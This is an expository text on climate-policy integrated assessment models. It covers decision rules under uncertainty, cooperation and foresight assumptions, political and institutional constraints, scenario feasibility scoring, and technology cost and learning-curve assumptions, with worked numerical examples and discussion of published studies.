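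MGA changes the objective but leaves the other equations unchanged. Price and Keppo's alternatives all assume the same technology costs, perfect foresight, and demand for energy services that does not respond to prices. An error in any of these assumptions affects all 15 alternatives in a scenario.

### Paths that are near-best under several equations

One remedy is to find the set of near-best solutions for each version of a model and keep the solutions that belong to every set. *G-ORACLE* (2026) describes earlier work that used this method across historical weather years to find energy systems that remain cheap in both windy and calm years. *Least-cost and 2 °C-compliant mitigation pathways robust to physical uncertainty* (Bossy, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) applies it across cost equations and objective functions.

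They began with about 2,000 temperature paths that stay below 2 °C and used a simple climate model to work out the emissions behind each one. They then calculated the cost of every path with six equations. All six include DICE's power law of abatement. Some add inertia, a linear term, or learning, which makes abatement cheaper as the world does more of it.

The team also used three objectives. One minimises total cost, discounted at 4%. Another minimises the largest burden in any year, as a share of output. The last minimises the relative difference between discounted costs in 2021–2060 and those in 2061–2100. Six equations and three objectives make 18 combinations, and the team kept the best 10% of paths for each. It repeated this for 1,000 versions of the climate model's physics.

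With discounted total cost as the objective, 78% of the near-best paths were common to all six equations. The table shows the overlap for the other two objectives and for all three together. Each figure is the median over the 1,000 versions.

| Objective | All six equations | Three with inertia | Three without inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak burden | 55% | 98% | 92% |
| Smallest gap between generations | 24% | 99% | 57% |
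| All three objectives together | 11% | 43% | 15% |

Two unrelated selections of 10% would share about 10% of their members, and 18 unrelated selections would share practically none. An overlap of 11% across all 18 is therefore far more than chance would produce, but some of it arises because the six equations share a term and the team fitted them to the same IPCC scenarios.

Adding inertia to the cost equations changes the near-best paths much more than adding learning does. Under the peak-burden objective, 93% of the near-best paths stayed the same when learning replaced a fixed yearly fall in costs, compared with 61% when inertia was added. To make the six equations comparable, Bossy and colleagues fitted them all to the same costs in 2030, 2050 and 2100. The researchers who tested the RESPONSE model had found no criterion for making equations with and without inertia comparable. But the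 fit is poor in 2030, when the equations with inertia give costs well above the IPCC range, so the comparison still reflects differences in the level of costs as well as in the shape of the cost curve.

In 96% of the climate versions, at least one path was near-best under all 18 combinations. These paths cut emissions fast until 2050 and later remove carbon dioxide from the air. The six equations gave less similar results when the climate was more sensitive to emissions, because staying below 2 °C then requires faster cuts, which inertia makes expensive.

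"Near-best" has a looser meaning here than in MGA. A slack of 10% limits how much more a path may cost, but the best 10% of a collection can include expensive paths if the collection has few cheap ones. Likewise, the paths that rank best on fairness between generations can still be unfair. With inertia, even the paths with the smallest gap make the present generation pay around ten times as much as the next, because staying below 2 °C requires so much early action. The larger overlap among equations with inertia therefore shows that they select the same paths, but not that those paths divide the cost evenly.

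### Rules for choosing when the future is uncertain

Near-best methods find paths that are cheap under a given set of equations. A planner who does not know which equations are right also needs a rule for comparing a path's results across the possible sets. The table gives the payoffs of three imaginary policies in three equally likely states of the world. Higher payoffs are better.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
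|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 0 | 7.3 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 4 | 6.7 | 4 | 3 |

The *expected value* rule selects the policy with the highest probability-weighted average payoff, which is A. *Maximin* selects the policy whose worst payoff is highest, which is B. *Minimax regret* selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is C. Regret is the difference between a policy's payoff in a state and the best payoff available in that state. The best payoffs are 12, 10 and 5, so C has regrets of 3, 3 and 1. Its largest regret, 3, is smaller than the largest regret of A or B.

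Maximin and minimax regret need no probabilities, which is attractive when people can't agree on any. But choosing a rule can have the same effect as choosing probabilities. If states 1 and 2 remain equally likely, C has the highest average when the probability of state 3 is between 43% and 67%, and B has the highest average above 67%. Maximin also picks B, so a planner who uses it acts like one who uses averages and believes that state 3 is more than twice as likely as the other two combined.

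Minimax regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds policy D, with payoffs of 15, 0 and 0. D is a poor choice under all three rules, but it raises the best payoff in state 1 to 15. C's largest regret rises to 6 while A's stays at 5, so the rule now selects A over C, although neither policy's payoffs have changed.

In *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report*, Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015) measured how much the choice of a carbon budget for 2010–2100 depends on the decision rule. They took abatement costs from 750 model runs and temperatures from 38 climate models, and fitted three damage curves to 20 published damage estimates.

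They compared three rules. The first averages over all models and all outcomes. The second averages the outcomes within each combination of models and then applies maximin across the combinations, so the most pessimistic combination determines the choice. The third uses only the worst outcome of any model.

Changing the decision rule moved the chosen budget by between 500 and almost 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equivalent to 0.25 to 1 °C of warming. That is as large as the effect of changing the discount rate. Basing the choice on the most pessimistic combination led to much stricter budgets, mainly because of disagreement about the damage curve. Considering only the worst outcome never led to a lenient budget or to one of the strictest, because a very strict budget also has a bad worst case if abatement turns out to be expensive.

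Drouet and colleagues also found that budgets consistent with 2 °C were never optimal under plain averaging, but that conclusion depended on the damage estimates then available. Hänsel and colleagues later maximised ordinary welfare in an updated DICE, and most of their runs stayed below 2 °C.

### Regret across a hundred model structures

*Robust decision making*, a method associated with the policy researcher Robert Lempert, uses such comparisons to improve policies. The analyst simulates a candidate policy in many futures, finds those in which it performs badly, revises the policy and tests it again. Researchers use the method under *deep uncertainty*, when the people involved in a decision do not know or cannot agree on the right model or its inputs. Many IAM studies only test policies and select from a fixed list of candidates.

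Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 model structures by combining published versions of four components: the socioeconomic scenario, the climate, abatement costs and damage. They calculated the best policy for each structure, then tested all 100 policies in every structure. They averaged over the uncertain parameters within each structure, which have probabilities, but assigned no probabilities to the structures themselves.

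The candidate policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidates get there later, and 30% get there only after 2100. Across all 10,000 combinations of policy and model structure, peak warming averages 2.6 °C and ranges from 1.8 to 5 °C. Under the selected policy, it averages 2.2 °C and never exceeds 2.6 °C.

The policy is strict because emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than is optimal causes four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret is 15 times as high. The worst cases come from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth. It is therefore crucial whether the list includes such structures, and economists still disagree about growth damage. Under minimax regret, a single extreme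 structure can determine the policy, no matter how unlikely most researchers think it is.

Rennels and colleagues also gave every structure equal weight and maximised average welfare. The resulting policy reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret policy. They attribute the gap to regret aversion, but the candidate with the smallest *average* regret also reaches zero in 2050. In the payoff table, average regret and average payoff rank the policies in the same order, because the best payoff in each state is the same for every policy. If regret is the plain difference in welfare, the same should hold for the 100 candidates. One possible explanation is that the team optimised the equal-weight policy freely but had to choose the low-regret policies from the list. Part of the gap may then come from the available candidates rather than the decision rule. Applying the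 average-welfare rule to the same 100 candidates would show whether it does.

### Several objectives at once

So far each policy has had a single payoff in each state. A *multi-objective* analysis, like the JUSTICE runs with separate goals for welfare and temperature, scores each policy on each goal. It can rule out a policy if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining policies to choose. In a single welfare function, the weights determine that choice in advance.

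In *From optimal to robust climate strategies*, Ferrari, Carlino and colleagues (2022) tested how robust emission paths were on several separate goals. They started with 360 paths already produced by RICE50+, a model that divides the world into 57 regions. Each path was optimal under one set of assumptions about the future and about values such as the discount rate. They simulated every path in 90 futures, combining five socioeconomic pathways, six equations for climate damage and three values of climate sensitivity. They scored the 32,400 results on welfare, temperature in 2100, and the income gap between rich and poor countries.

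The team summarised each path's scores across the 90 futures with seven measures. Maximin uses the worst score, and *maximax* uses the best. A third measure divides the average by the spread, after adding 1 to each, and so penalises unusually good results as much as bad ones. The other four are versions of a weighted compromise:

R = β · (average over all futures) + (1 − β) · (average over the worst tenth)

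A β near 1 suits a planner who trusts the average, and a β near 0 suits one who worries about the worst cases. For each goal, the team ranked the 360 paths on every measure and selected the path whose worst ranking was highest. It also selected a compromise path by applying the same rule across all goals and measures.

The four selected paths are much closer together than the original 360. All four cut emissions rapidly until 2050 and keep warming in 2100 below 2 °C in nearly every future. Only the path selected for equality sometimes exceeds that limit.

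The main reason is that each original path is tailored to one future. Under mild damage and a low climate sensitivity, the best path in RICE50+ cuts emissions slowly, while under severe damage and a high sensitivity it cuts them fast. The slow path does very badly in the harsh futures. When all the paths are tested in the same 90 futures, those that fit only one kind of future rank low on at least one measure, and the selection removes them.

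Part of the narrowing comes from selecting only four paths, since four numbers drawn at random from a uniform distribution span, on average, 60% of its range. Comparing the selected paths with random sets of four would show how much of the remaining narrowing comes from the robustness test.

The selection narrows only the range of recommended policies, which Ferrari and colleagues describe as a reduction in uncertainty. The 90 futures are the same before and after the selection, and it adds no information about climate sensitivity or damage. In the payoff table, likewise, a planner who settles on C will still receive 9, 7 or 4 depending on the state. The four paths contain similar policies even though the future is unknown, which is useful to a government but does not make a forecast of warming or income more precise. The selected paths also come from one model and one way of ranking, so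 another model could produce a similarly narrow range around a different policy.

Rankings also don't show how much the paths differ. If welfare in RICE50+ varies as little between policies as it does in DICE, a path ranked 200th on welfare may be only slightly worse than the one ranked first. Reporting the loss in welfare beside each rank would show whether a conflict between goals is serious.

The agreement also weakens at the regional level. Under the compromise path, all developed countries reach net-zero emissions by 2050, while sub-Saharan Africa, Central America, the Middle East and parts of South Asia cut emissions by 60% to 80% from what they would otherwise be. Under the path selected for welfare, the 2050 cut is 35 percentage points smaller in North Africa and 18 points smaller in Central America. The path selected for temperature requires almost every region to reach net zero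 by 2050. Rich countries' emissions are similar under all four paths, so the choice of goal mainly determines how fast poorer countries must cut theirs. The runs include no payments from rich countries to poor ones, which could allow rich countries to fund cuts in poorer countries.

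## Changing incentives, foresight and politics

The planner in DICE decides for every country, knows the whole future and does not face elections. An analyst can drop each assumption separately and measure how much the projection changes.

### Regions that count only their own damage

Suppose the world has two regions, North and South. North cuts its emissions by x billion tonnes and South by y billion tonnes, at a cost of 5x² and 5y² billion dollars, so the last tonne costs North $10x and South $10y. Each tonne avoided, wherever it happens, prevents $30 of damage in North and $20 in South. If North cares only about itself, it minimises

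5x² − 30(x + y)

North cannot control y, so it cuts until the last tonne costs $30, which gives x = 3. By the same reasoning, South stops at y = 2. A joint planner counts the full $50 of damage for every tonne, so each region cuts 5 billion tonnes. The table shows both outcomes, and a third in which South leaves the joint plan while North keeps to it. Each region's gain is the damage it avoids minus its own costs.

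| | Each for itself | Joint planner | South leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts by North and South, billion tonnes | 3 and 2 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 2 |
| Gain for North, $ billion | 105 | 175 | 85 |
| Gain for South, $ billion | 80 | 75 | 120 |
| Total gain, $ billion | 185 | 250 | 205 |

The outcome in the first column is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither region can do better by changing only its own cut. Cooperation doubles the cuts and raises the total gain by 35%, but leaves South slightly worse off. If North paid South between $5 billion and $70 billion, both would be better off than acting alone. *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment* points out that the usual global optimum assumes such transfers from rich countries to poor ones, and gives rich countries' reluctance to pay as one reason no such deal exists.

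*Simple Rules* also distinguishes countries that can commit to future policies from countries that adjust their policies to the carbon already in the air. The outcomes can differ, because a country that expects others to clean up later has less reason to cut emissions now. They are the same in that paper's model, and also in the example above, where each region's best cut does not depend on what the other does.

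### Cooperation in RICE50+

*Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* (Gazzotti, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) makes the same comparison with RICE50+, a 57-region model related to DICE. In the cooperative runs, one planner maximises a global welfare function. In the non-cooperative runs, each region maximises its own welfare, taking the other regions' plans as given, and the solver repeats the calculation until it reaches a Nash equilibrium. The ranges in the table cover the middle 80% of results across socioeconomic pathways, damage functions, discount rates and degrees of inequality aversion.

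| Run | Warming in 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No emission cuts | 3.65 °C | 2.99–4.49 °C |
| Each region for itself | 3.0 °C | 2.10–4.19 °C |
| Joint planner | 1.80 °C | 1.53–2.31 °C |

Regions acting only in their own interest therefore achieve about a third of the reduction in warming they would achieve by cooperating. That is a large share for 57 regions. If they were identical and had the cost curve from the two-region example, each would make less than 2% of the joint cut.

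Three features of RICE50+ probably explain the difference. First, some players are large, and India, China and the United States cut their 2050 emissions by between 20% and 75% out of self-interest. Second, the joint planner faces limits, because nearly every region cuts close to its maximum potential under cooperation and no region may raise its cut by more than 20 percentage points in five years. Third, the marginal cost of abatement includes a term in the fourth power of the cut, which makes the first cuts far cheaper than the last. If marginal cost consisted of that term alone, a region that counted only 1/57 of the damage would still make 36% of the joint cut.

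Non-cooperative results also depend on how the modeller groups countries into regions. RICE50+ treats each European Union country as a separate player but combines many smaller African countries into one. Merging countries assumes that they cooperate with each other, even in a run meant to have no cooperation, while splitting up a bloc that negotiates together leaves out cooperation that exists. Chiani and colleagues used a version of RICE50+ with only five regions, in which "Asia" takes into account the damage to all of Asia even when it acts only in its own interest. Non-cooperative results from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. Running one version with several regional groupings would show how much of the gap between 3.0 °C and 1.80 °C depends on the grouping.

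Countries' 2030 pledges under the Paris Agreement give a rough check on the model runs. Gazzotti and colleagues found that most pledges are closer to the non-cooperative runs than to the cooperative ones. India pledged even less than its own interest would justify in the model, while the European Union's pledge came close to the cooperative level. The EU result is less surprising if its members bargain as one player. The non-cooperative run looks like the better starting point for a forecast, though countries may not deliver the emission cuts they pledged.

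Whether regions cooperate also affects how much some inputs matter. The discount rate affects warming about equally with and without cooperation, but socioeconomic pathways and damage functions produce a much wider range of results when regions act alone. Limits on abatement may be part of the reason, since a planner already cutting emissions as fast as the model allows cannot cut faster in response to worse damage. If so, the narrow range under cooperation partly reflects this constraint, like the identical 2030 cuts in DICE.

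In both settings, climate change widens the gap between rich and poor countries. Even under full cooperation, the ratio of incomes in the top and bottom tenths of the world population in 2100 is 117% higher than without warming. If cooperation starts only in 2030, it is 148% higher. Aversion to inequality in the objective function shifts abatement costs towards richer regions but barely reduces the gap. However, all the main runs use damage functions in which heat slows economic growth, and in one of the four versions cooperation narrows the gap by about 5% instead. With DICE's smaller damage, regions would also have less reason to cut emissions on their own.

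### Planners who see only a few years ahead

The selfish regions in RICE50+ still have perfect foresight. To remove it, modellers solve the problem in short windows instead of all at once:

1. Minimise cost over the first window, say ten years, given the power plants and factories that already exist.
2. Fix the decisions for that window.
3. Move to the next window, carrying over the plants, the carbon already emitted and any fall in technology costs.
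4. Repeat until the end of the century.

Modellers call this approach *myopic*. It needs a rule for plants that outlast the planning window, because charging the full cost of a 40-year plant to a ten-year window would discourage the planner from building it. A common solution is to spread the building cost over the plant's life and count only the share that falls within the window.

An invented example shows how foresight changes investment. A country needs one power plant for the next 40 years. A coal plant costs $30 million a year to pay off and another $30 million a year to run, while a low-carbon plant costs $80 million a year to pay off and nothing to run. From year 11, a carbon price adds to the coal plant's yearly cost. If the country closes the coal plant early, it must still pay off the debt. The table leaves out discounting.

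| Yearly carbon charge from year 11 | Cost with perfect foresight | Cost with ten-year windows | Years of coal with ten-year windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $3.2 billion | $3.6 billion | 40 |
| $60 million | $3.2 billion | $3.9 billion | 10 |

With perfect foresight, the planner builds the low-carbon plant at once in both cases. The myopic planner sees ten years without a carbon price and builds coal. At the higher charge, running the coal plant once the charge applies costs $90 million a year, more than a new low-carbon plant, so the planner abandons it and pays for two plants. The total cost is 22% higher than with foresight. At the lower charge, the coal plant costs $70 million a year to run, so the planner keeps it open. The total cost is only 12.5% higher than with foresight, but the plant emits for all 40 years.

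For any charge between about $27 million and $50 million, foresight alone determines whether the country burns coal for 40 years or not at all. With 20-year windows, the upper limit of this range falls to $40 million and the lower limit stays at about $27 million, so analysts should also vary the window length. Foresight would make no difference if the carbon price applied from the first year, because both planners would see the same costs. It matters most when policy is due to change abruptly and equipment lasts a long time.

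New technologies raise a similar problem. Gong, Minooei Fard and Tahri (2025) explain in *Improving accuracy, complexity and policy relevance* that many process-based IAMs let renewables become cheaper as the world builds more of them, and that a planner with perfect foresight takes this into account. It may then buy expensive equipment early to lower later prices. A myopic planner pays today's price but doesn't count benefits beyond its planning window, so it buys less and the price falls more slowly.

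A carbon budget for the whole century is also difficult to impose in a myopic run. Optimising over ten years at a time ignores the need to save some of the budget for later, so the early windows use it up and the later ones may have no solution. The modeller has to divide the budget into yearly caps or impose a rising carbon price. Caps taken from a run with perfect foresight bring some of that foresight into the myopic run. A comparison between myopic and perfect-foresight models should therefore use the same caps in both, or the result will combine the effect of foresight with that of the caps.

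Removing foresight from one decision can help show where it matters. Gazzotti and colleagues fixed each region's saving rate on a path starting from its historical value, instead of letting the planner choose it. Rerunning some cases with optimised saving gave slightly lower emissions and temperatures, and the findings on inequality held or became stronger. Foresight about saving therefore matters little for these results in RICE50+. Every run kept foresight about abatement, so the comparison does not show its effect.

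### Public opinion as part of the model

In all these models, somebody still chooses climate policy to maximise or minimise something. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, built a model with no planner and no objective function, in which policy results from public opinion. (Frances Moore also led the synthesis of social cost of carbon estimates discussed earlier.)

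The population consists of supporters of climate policy, opponents and people who are neutral. Policy is a single carbon price, which changes when enough people want it to. The number needed depends on *status quo bias*, the tendency of political institutions to leave things as they are. The carbon price represents policy in the rich countries of the OECD, and the rest of the world follows the same path of emission cuts after a delay.

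Several feedbacks connect these parts. People drift towards the opinions common in their social circle. Unusual warmth can persuade them that the climate is changing, although they may get used to it and compare each year only with the previous eight years. A new law can signal what society approves of and so change opinion further. It can also create an industry that lobbies for more such laws, or provoke an established industry to lobby against them. Supporters who change their own behaviour, for example by installing solar panels, become more persuasive. Clean technology gets cheaper as its use grows. Warming also reduces emissions, by about 3% per degree in the central estimate.

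These feedbacks can create thresholds. If support for climate policy starts too low, nobody introduces the carbon price that would make clean technology cheaper. Under some settings, personal behaviour has a small direct effect on emissions but still matters a great deal, because it increases public support enough to change policy. Moore and colleagues chose those settings to show tipping points, and found such conditions to be uncommon when they compared the model with data.

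For that comparison, they ran parts of the model 20,000 times and gave more weight to parameter values that reproduced opinion and carbon prices in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020. They used the effect of Sweden's carbon price to constrain two more parameters, and sampled the other 11 mostly from uniform distributions. They then ran the full model 100,000 times to 2100 and grouped similar paths with a clustering algorithm.

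| Cluster | Share of runs | Warming in 2091–2100 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Emissions peak in the early 2030s and reach zero by 2080 |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads fast and emissions reach zero by 2060 |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Same carbon price as the modal path, but weak technology |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | Policy strengthens after 2040 and emissions peak around 2050 |
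| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | Divided opinion and rigid institutions delay policy until after 2080 |

Every cluster stays below the 3.9 °C of warming in the model's baseline without climate policy. None limits warming to 1.5 °C, but the model could hardly have produced such a path because it includes no technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

To find out what drives the spread, Moore and colleagues fitted random forests to the carbon price in 2030 and to total emissions up to 2100. The influential parameters included how persuasive people are, how much they mix with those who disagree, the status quo bias, the perception of warming, and the effectiveness of clean technology. The "technical challenges" cluster has the same policy as the modal path but ends up 0.7 °C warmer, which shows why cost and politics belong in the same model.

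The percentages are less certain than the mechanisms. Seven years of data are weak evidence of how political institutions will respond over eighty, and Moore and colleagues report that the comparison was not very informative about the policy parameters. Carbon prices also leave out subsidies and regulations, for which comparable data were not readily available. The most important limitation is that the model does not represent public opinion separately for countries outside the OECD, which produce most emissions. Moore and colleagues note that the modal path closely resembles estimates based on current policies and pledges, which they did not use as inputs. The path's 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050 is within the range of 23 to 40 billion from those estimates, but its 38 billion in 2030 is above their range of 30 to 36 billion.

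### Limits on what governments can do

A simpler way to add politics is to keep the cost-minimising planner but limit the climate policies it can choose. Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, did this in eight process-based IAMs. They used an index of government effectiveness, projected to improve as countries develop, to cap the carbon price and the yearly rate of emission cuts in regions with low scores. The caps loosen as the score rises. They used past reductions in sulphur dioxide pollution as one guide to what governments can achieve.

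Without these caps, the most ambitious paths had about a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6 °C. With them, the chance fell to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model and on how strict the caps were. Adding constraints can never let a planner cut emissions faster, so the informative results are the size of the fall and how it compares with the effect of other constraints. Limits on the growth of technologies such as wind, solar and carbon capture mattered much less in nearly all the models.

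Bertram and colleagues also tested a case in which government effectiveness stays at its 2020 level. Combined with the technology limits and no extra effort to reduce energy demand, even the strictest policy had only about a 30–50% chance of keeping peak warming below 2 °C. Results also varied between models. With improving institutions and the technology limits, three models could keep emissions between 2023 and net zero to 550–700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, while three others could get no lower than 900–1,000 billion. The lower range gave about a 75% chance of keeping warming below 1.8 °C, and the higher range about 40%.

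The constraints also interact. For a fixed carbon budget, the technology limits alone less than doubled the carbon price in most models. The institutional caps alone doubled or tripled it in the countries with the most effective governments, which had to make up for slower cuts elsewhere. Together, the constraints raised it three- to fourfold. Countries that must decarbonise faster reach the limits on building wind and solar power sooner, so testing either constraint alone underestimates its effect. Lower energy demand in rich countries and faster electrification reduced the increase to about a doubling, but Bertram and colleagues did not account for the economic cost or political difficulty of achieving either.

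### Scoring finished scenarios

Analysts can also assess a model's scenarios afterwards, without changing the model. *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) scores the scenarios from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C with 24 indicators of geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional obstacles. Each indicator gets a level of concern for each decade. For example, a rise in wind power's share of electricity of 10 percentage points in a decade is a medium concern, and a rise of 20 points is a high one. A guide from IIASA, Brutschin's institute, describes low concern as change documented in the literature, medium concern as plausible extrapolation, and high concern as an unprecedented and speculative rate of change.

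Brutschin and colleagues found that institutions were a main source of concern, because many scenarios require fast emissions cuts where governments are weak. Few scenarios came up against physical limits such as the supply of wind or sunlight. They also found that early action is more disruptive at first but avoids larger, more persistent problems later in the century.

These scores depend on the thresholds and on how the analyst combines the dimensions. Brutschin and colleagues provide an online tool for testing sensitivity to the thresholds. They combine concerns with a geometric mean, so that a good result on one dimension compensates less for a bad one on another. This works when high scores are good. If 1 stands for low concern and 3 for high, the geometric mean of the two is 1.7, compared with an ordinary mean of 2, which makes a serious concern look milder. Reporting the worst dimension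 beside the average would avoid this problem.

Beath, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *An exploration and evaluation framework for climate change mitigation scenarios*, score scenarios relative to one another, from 0 to 1, on seven dimensions, which mostly avoids fixed thresholds. The dimensions include both feasibility and desirable qualities, such as fairness between regions. Of 230 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C by 2100, only 102 reported enough data, and 49 of those came from versions of a single model, REMIND. The team sorted the 102 scenarios into four typical strategies and picked one scenario to illustrate each.

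Relative scores have the same weakness as minimax regret, since adding or removing an extreme scenario can change the scores of all the others. They also depend on the model, not only the strategy. When three models ran the same scenario, REMIND's version scored worse on most dimensions, with the largest gap on economic feasibility. Beath and colleagues found no scenario in the best fifth for both fairness and social resilience, but they could not tell whether such a scenario is impossible or whether nobody had tried to make one.

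Screening scenarios can still change a headline result. *Global fossil fuel reduction pathways under different climate mitigation strategies and ambitions* (Achakulwisut, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) reports that natural gas supply falls by 42% on average between 2020 and 2050 in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. In the subset of those scenarios that keeps carbon removal within limits derived from expert consensus, the fall is 84%. The same screening changes the fall in coal supply only from 95% to 99%.

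### Political limits as facts or as choices

Modellers disagree about whether to include political limits in the model. The case for including them is that the planner can then adjust the path in response. If weak institutions slow emissions cuts in one region, the solver calculates what other regions must do and what it costs, whereas scoring the original path afterwards only marks it as doubtful. Bertram and colleagues argue that benchmarks based on cost alone are biased, because they require the fastest change in the places least able to deliver it.

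The opposing argument is that political limits can change, partly in response to advice based on models. A government told that fast cuts are infeasible may stop attempting them, which helps make the projection true. Past judgements of feasibility also give reason for caution. Bertram and colleagues recall that prominent earlier work considered immediate participation by every country from 2010 necessary for staying below 2 °C. That participation did not happen, but clean technology improved faster than expected and kept the target within reach. Brutschin and colleagues therefore present their scores as a way to identify where concerns lie, not as a final judgement of feasibility.

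Stating the purpose of a model run resolves much of the dispute over political limits. A forecast should include them because governments will face them, but a run that advises governments should treat at least some of them as choices. Running the model both ways is better still, because the difference measures what stronger institutions would be worth. Bertram and colleagues come close to this with their cases of frozen and improving governance, although none of their models explains how a government would become more effective.

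### Many decision makers with their own rules

*Agent-based models* go further and replace the planner with many separate households, firms or officials, each following its own rules. Gong and colleagues recommend them for modelling transitions that involve very different decision makers and sudden changes, including when projecting the effects of current national policies.

An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows what a model can leave out when it represents many households as a single average decision maker. In a village of 100 households, one installs a heat pump without any encouragement, the next does so once one other household has, the next once two have, and so on up to 99. Each installation triggers another until the whole village has switched. If the household that was waiting for one other instead waits for two, nobody follows the first household. The average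 number of others that households wait for rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of heat pumps falls from 100 to 1.

An analyst who varies only the average in such a model will miss the cause of the change. The test also has to vary the differences between agents and the links between them. If the rules include chance, the analyst needs many runs of each setting to separate the effect of an assumption from random variation.

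*Game-theoretic models* have fewer players but let them anticipate one another, as the regions in RICE50+ do. Gong and colleagues suggest using them to model competition between established firms and newcomers, strategic pricing and fossil fuel extraction. In a standard process-based IAM, competition is perfect and prices equal production costs. Suppose an established fuel costs $40 to produce and a clean substitute costs $50. The standard model sets the price at $40, and the substitute never sells. A producer with market power might instead charge $60, which would let the substitute in, or $49 to keep it out, and production costs alone don't determine which it will choose.

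Gong and colleagues do not expect either type to replace IAMs, since any replacement would also have to calculate consistent flows of energy and emissions for the whole world. They suggest using the results to widen the range of scenarios that IAMs explore. They also think no current quantitative model represents institutional change well. Even in Moore and colleagues' model, where policy follows opinion, the status quo bias has a fixed underlying value in each run, so no country reforms its political system before 2100.

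## Changing the cost and availability of technologies

The decision makers in a model can only choose among the technologies that the modeller has given them. An analyst can change what a technology costs, how much of it the model may use, and how fast it may grow. In a model that minimises total cost, where xᵢ(t) is the amount of technology i in period t and pᵢ(t) is its unit cost, these are separate changes:

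| Lever | What the analyst changes |
|---|---|
| Cost | the path of pᵢ(t) |
| Availability | a cap, xᵢ(t) ≤ Rᵢ, which is zero for a banned technology |
| Growth | a speed limit, xᵢ(t+1) ≤ (1 + g) · xᵢ(t) + s |

Here g is the highest growth rate the model allows, and s is a small amount that lets a new technology start from nothing.

If a model builds little solar power by 2050, any of these settings could be the reason. The *shadow price* of each constraint, which most solvers calculate, can help modellers find the cause. It is the amount by which total cost would fall if the modeller loosened the constraint by one unit. If a growth limit has a shadow price of zero, it is not restricting growth.

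### Small cost changes and large swings

In the earlier example, wind power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and interchangeable solar power costs $51, so the cheapest system is all wind. If solar falls to $49, the cheapest system becomes all solar. This 4% price drop replaces the whole system because total cost is the sum of each technology's price times its quantity, and nothing limits the share of the cheaper one.

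Resource limits make the switch gradual. The planner uses the best sites first, so later plants cost more. Suppose each further percentage point of supply from wind or solar raises the cost of the next plant of that kind by 10 cents, starting from $50 for wind and $51 for solar. The planner builds both until the next plant of each kind costs the same, which happens at 55% wind and 45% solar. If all solar plants then become $2 cheaper, wind's share falls only to 45% and solar's rises to 55%.

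Growth limits instead slow the switch. If solar supplies 2% of electricity today and demand stays constant, a growth limit of 10% a year holds its share to 22% after 25 years, and a limit of 15% holds it to 66%. With a limit of 20%, solar can supply all electricity by then. The planner would switch at once without a limit, so the projected share in that year depends only on the limit.

A growth limit can also hide the effect of cost. While the limit binds, cutting the price of solar from $49 to $30 does not change how much the planner builds. An analyst who varied only the price within this range would conclude that it hardly matters, because the limit determines how much is built. A limit likewise determined the result in the DICE runs that all cut emissions by 24% in 2030. The analyst therefore has to vary cost and growth limits together.

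### Costs that fall with production

Many technologies get cheaper as the world makes more of them. *Wright's law*, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, describes this with a power function:

c(x) = c₀ · (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, and c₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀. Each doubling of x reduces the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), called the *learning rate*. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by about 1,000. They reduce the cost to 11% of its starting value at a learning rate of 20%, but only to 35% at a rate of 10%, so a modest difference in the assumed learning rate changes the final cost by a factor of about three.

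Production of new technologies doubles quickly. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. At this pace, production doubles about every two years. If each doubling cuts costs by 20% (a learning rate of 20%), costs fall by about 11% a year, close to the roughly 10% a year they found for solar, wind and batteries.

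Another equation, a generalised form of *Moore's law*, makes cost fall by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of production. The two equations forecast past costs about equally well, because production of most improving technologies has grown exponentially. But they have opposite implications for policy. Buying solar panels early makes later ones cheaper under Wright's law, whereas under Moore's law a government could wait and get the same price cut without buying any early. Production may also not itself lower costs. Way and colleagues treat it as a measurable proxy for effort and research, which do.

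Many models use a cost path calculated in advance as a fixed input. Solar power then costs the same in 2040 whether the world has built a great deal of it or none. When the model itself simulates learning, costs fall as the world builds more, so the analyst cannot set the 2040 cost directly and instead varies the starting cost and the learning rate. Limiting how much solar can be built or how fast it can grow then also keeps it expensive.

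Learning inside the model also makes it cheaper to concentrate production in one technology. Suppose two technologies are identical and have a learning rate of 20%. If the planner puts all production into one, it goes through ten doublings and its cost falls to 11% of the initial level, whereas if production is split evenly, each goes through only nine and both costs fall to 13%. The planner therefore picks one arbitrarily. The problem is no longer convex, so a blend of two near-best systems can be worse than either. A solver may also stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution overall, so the analyst should restart it from several points.

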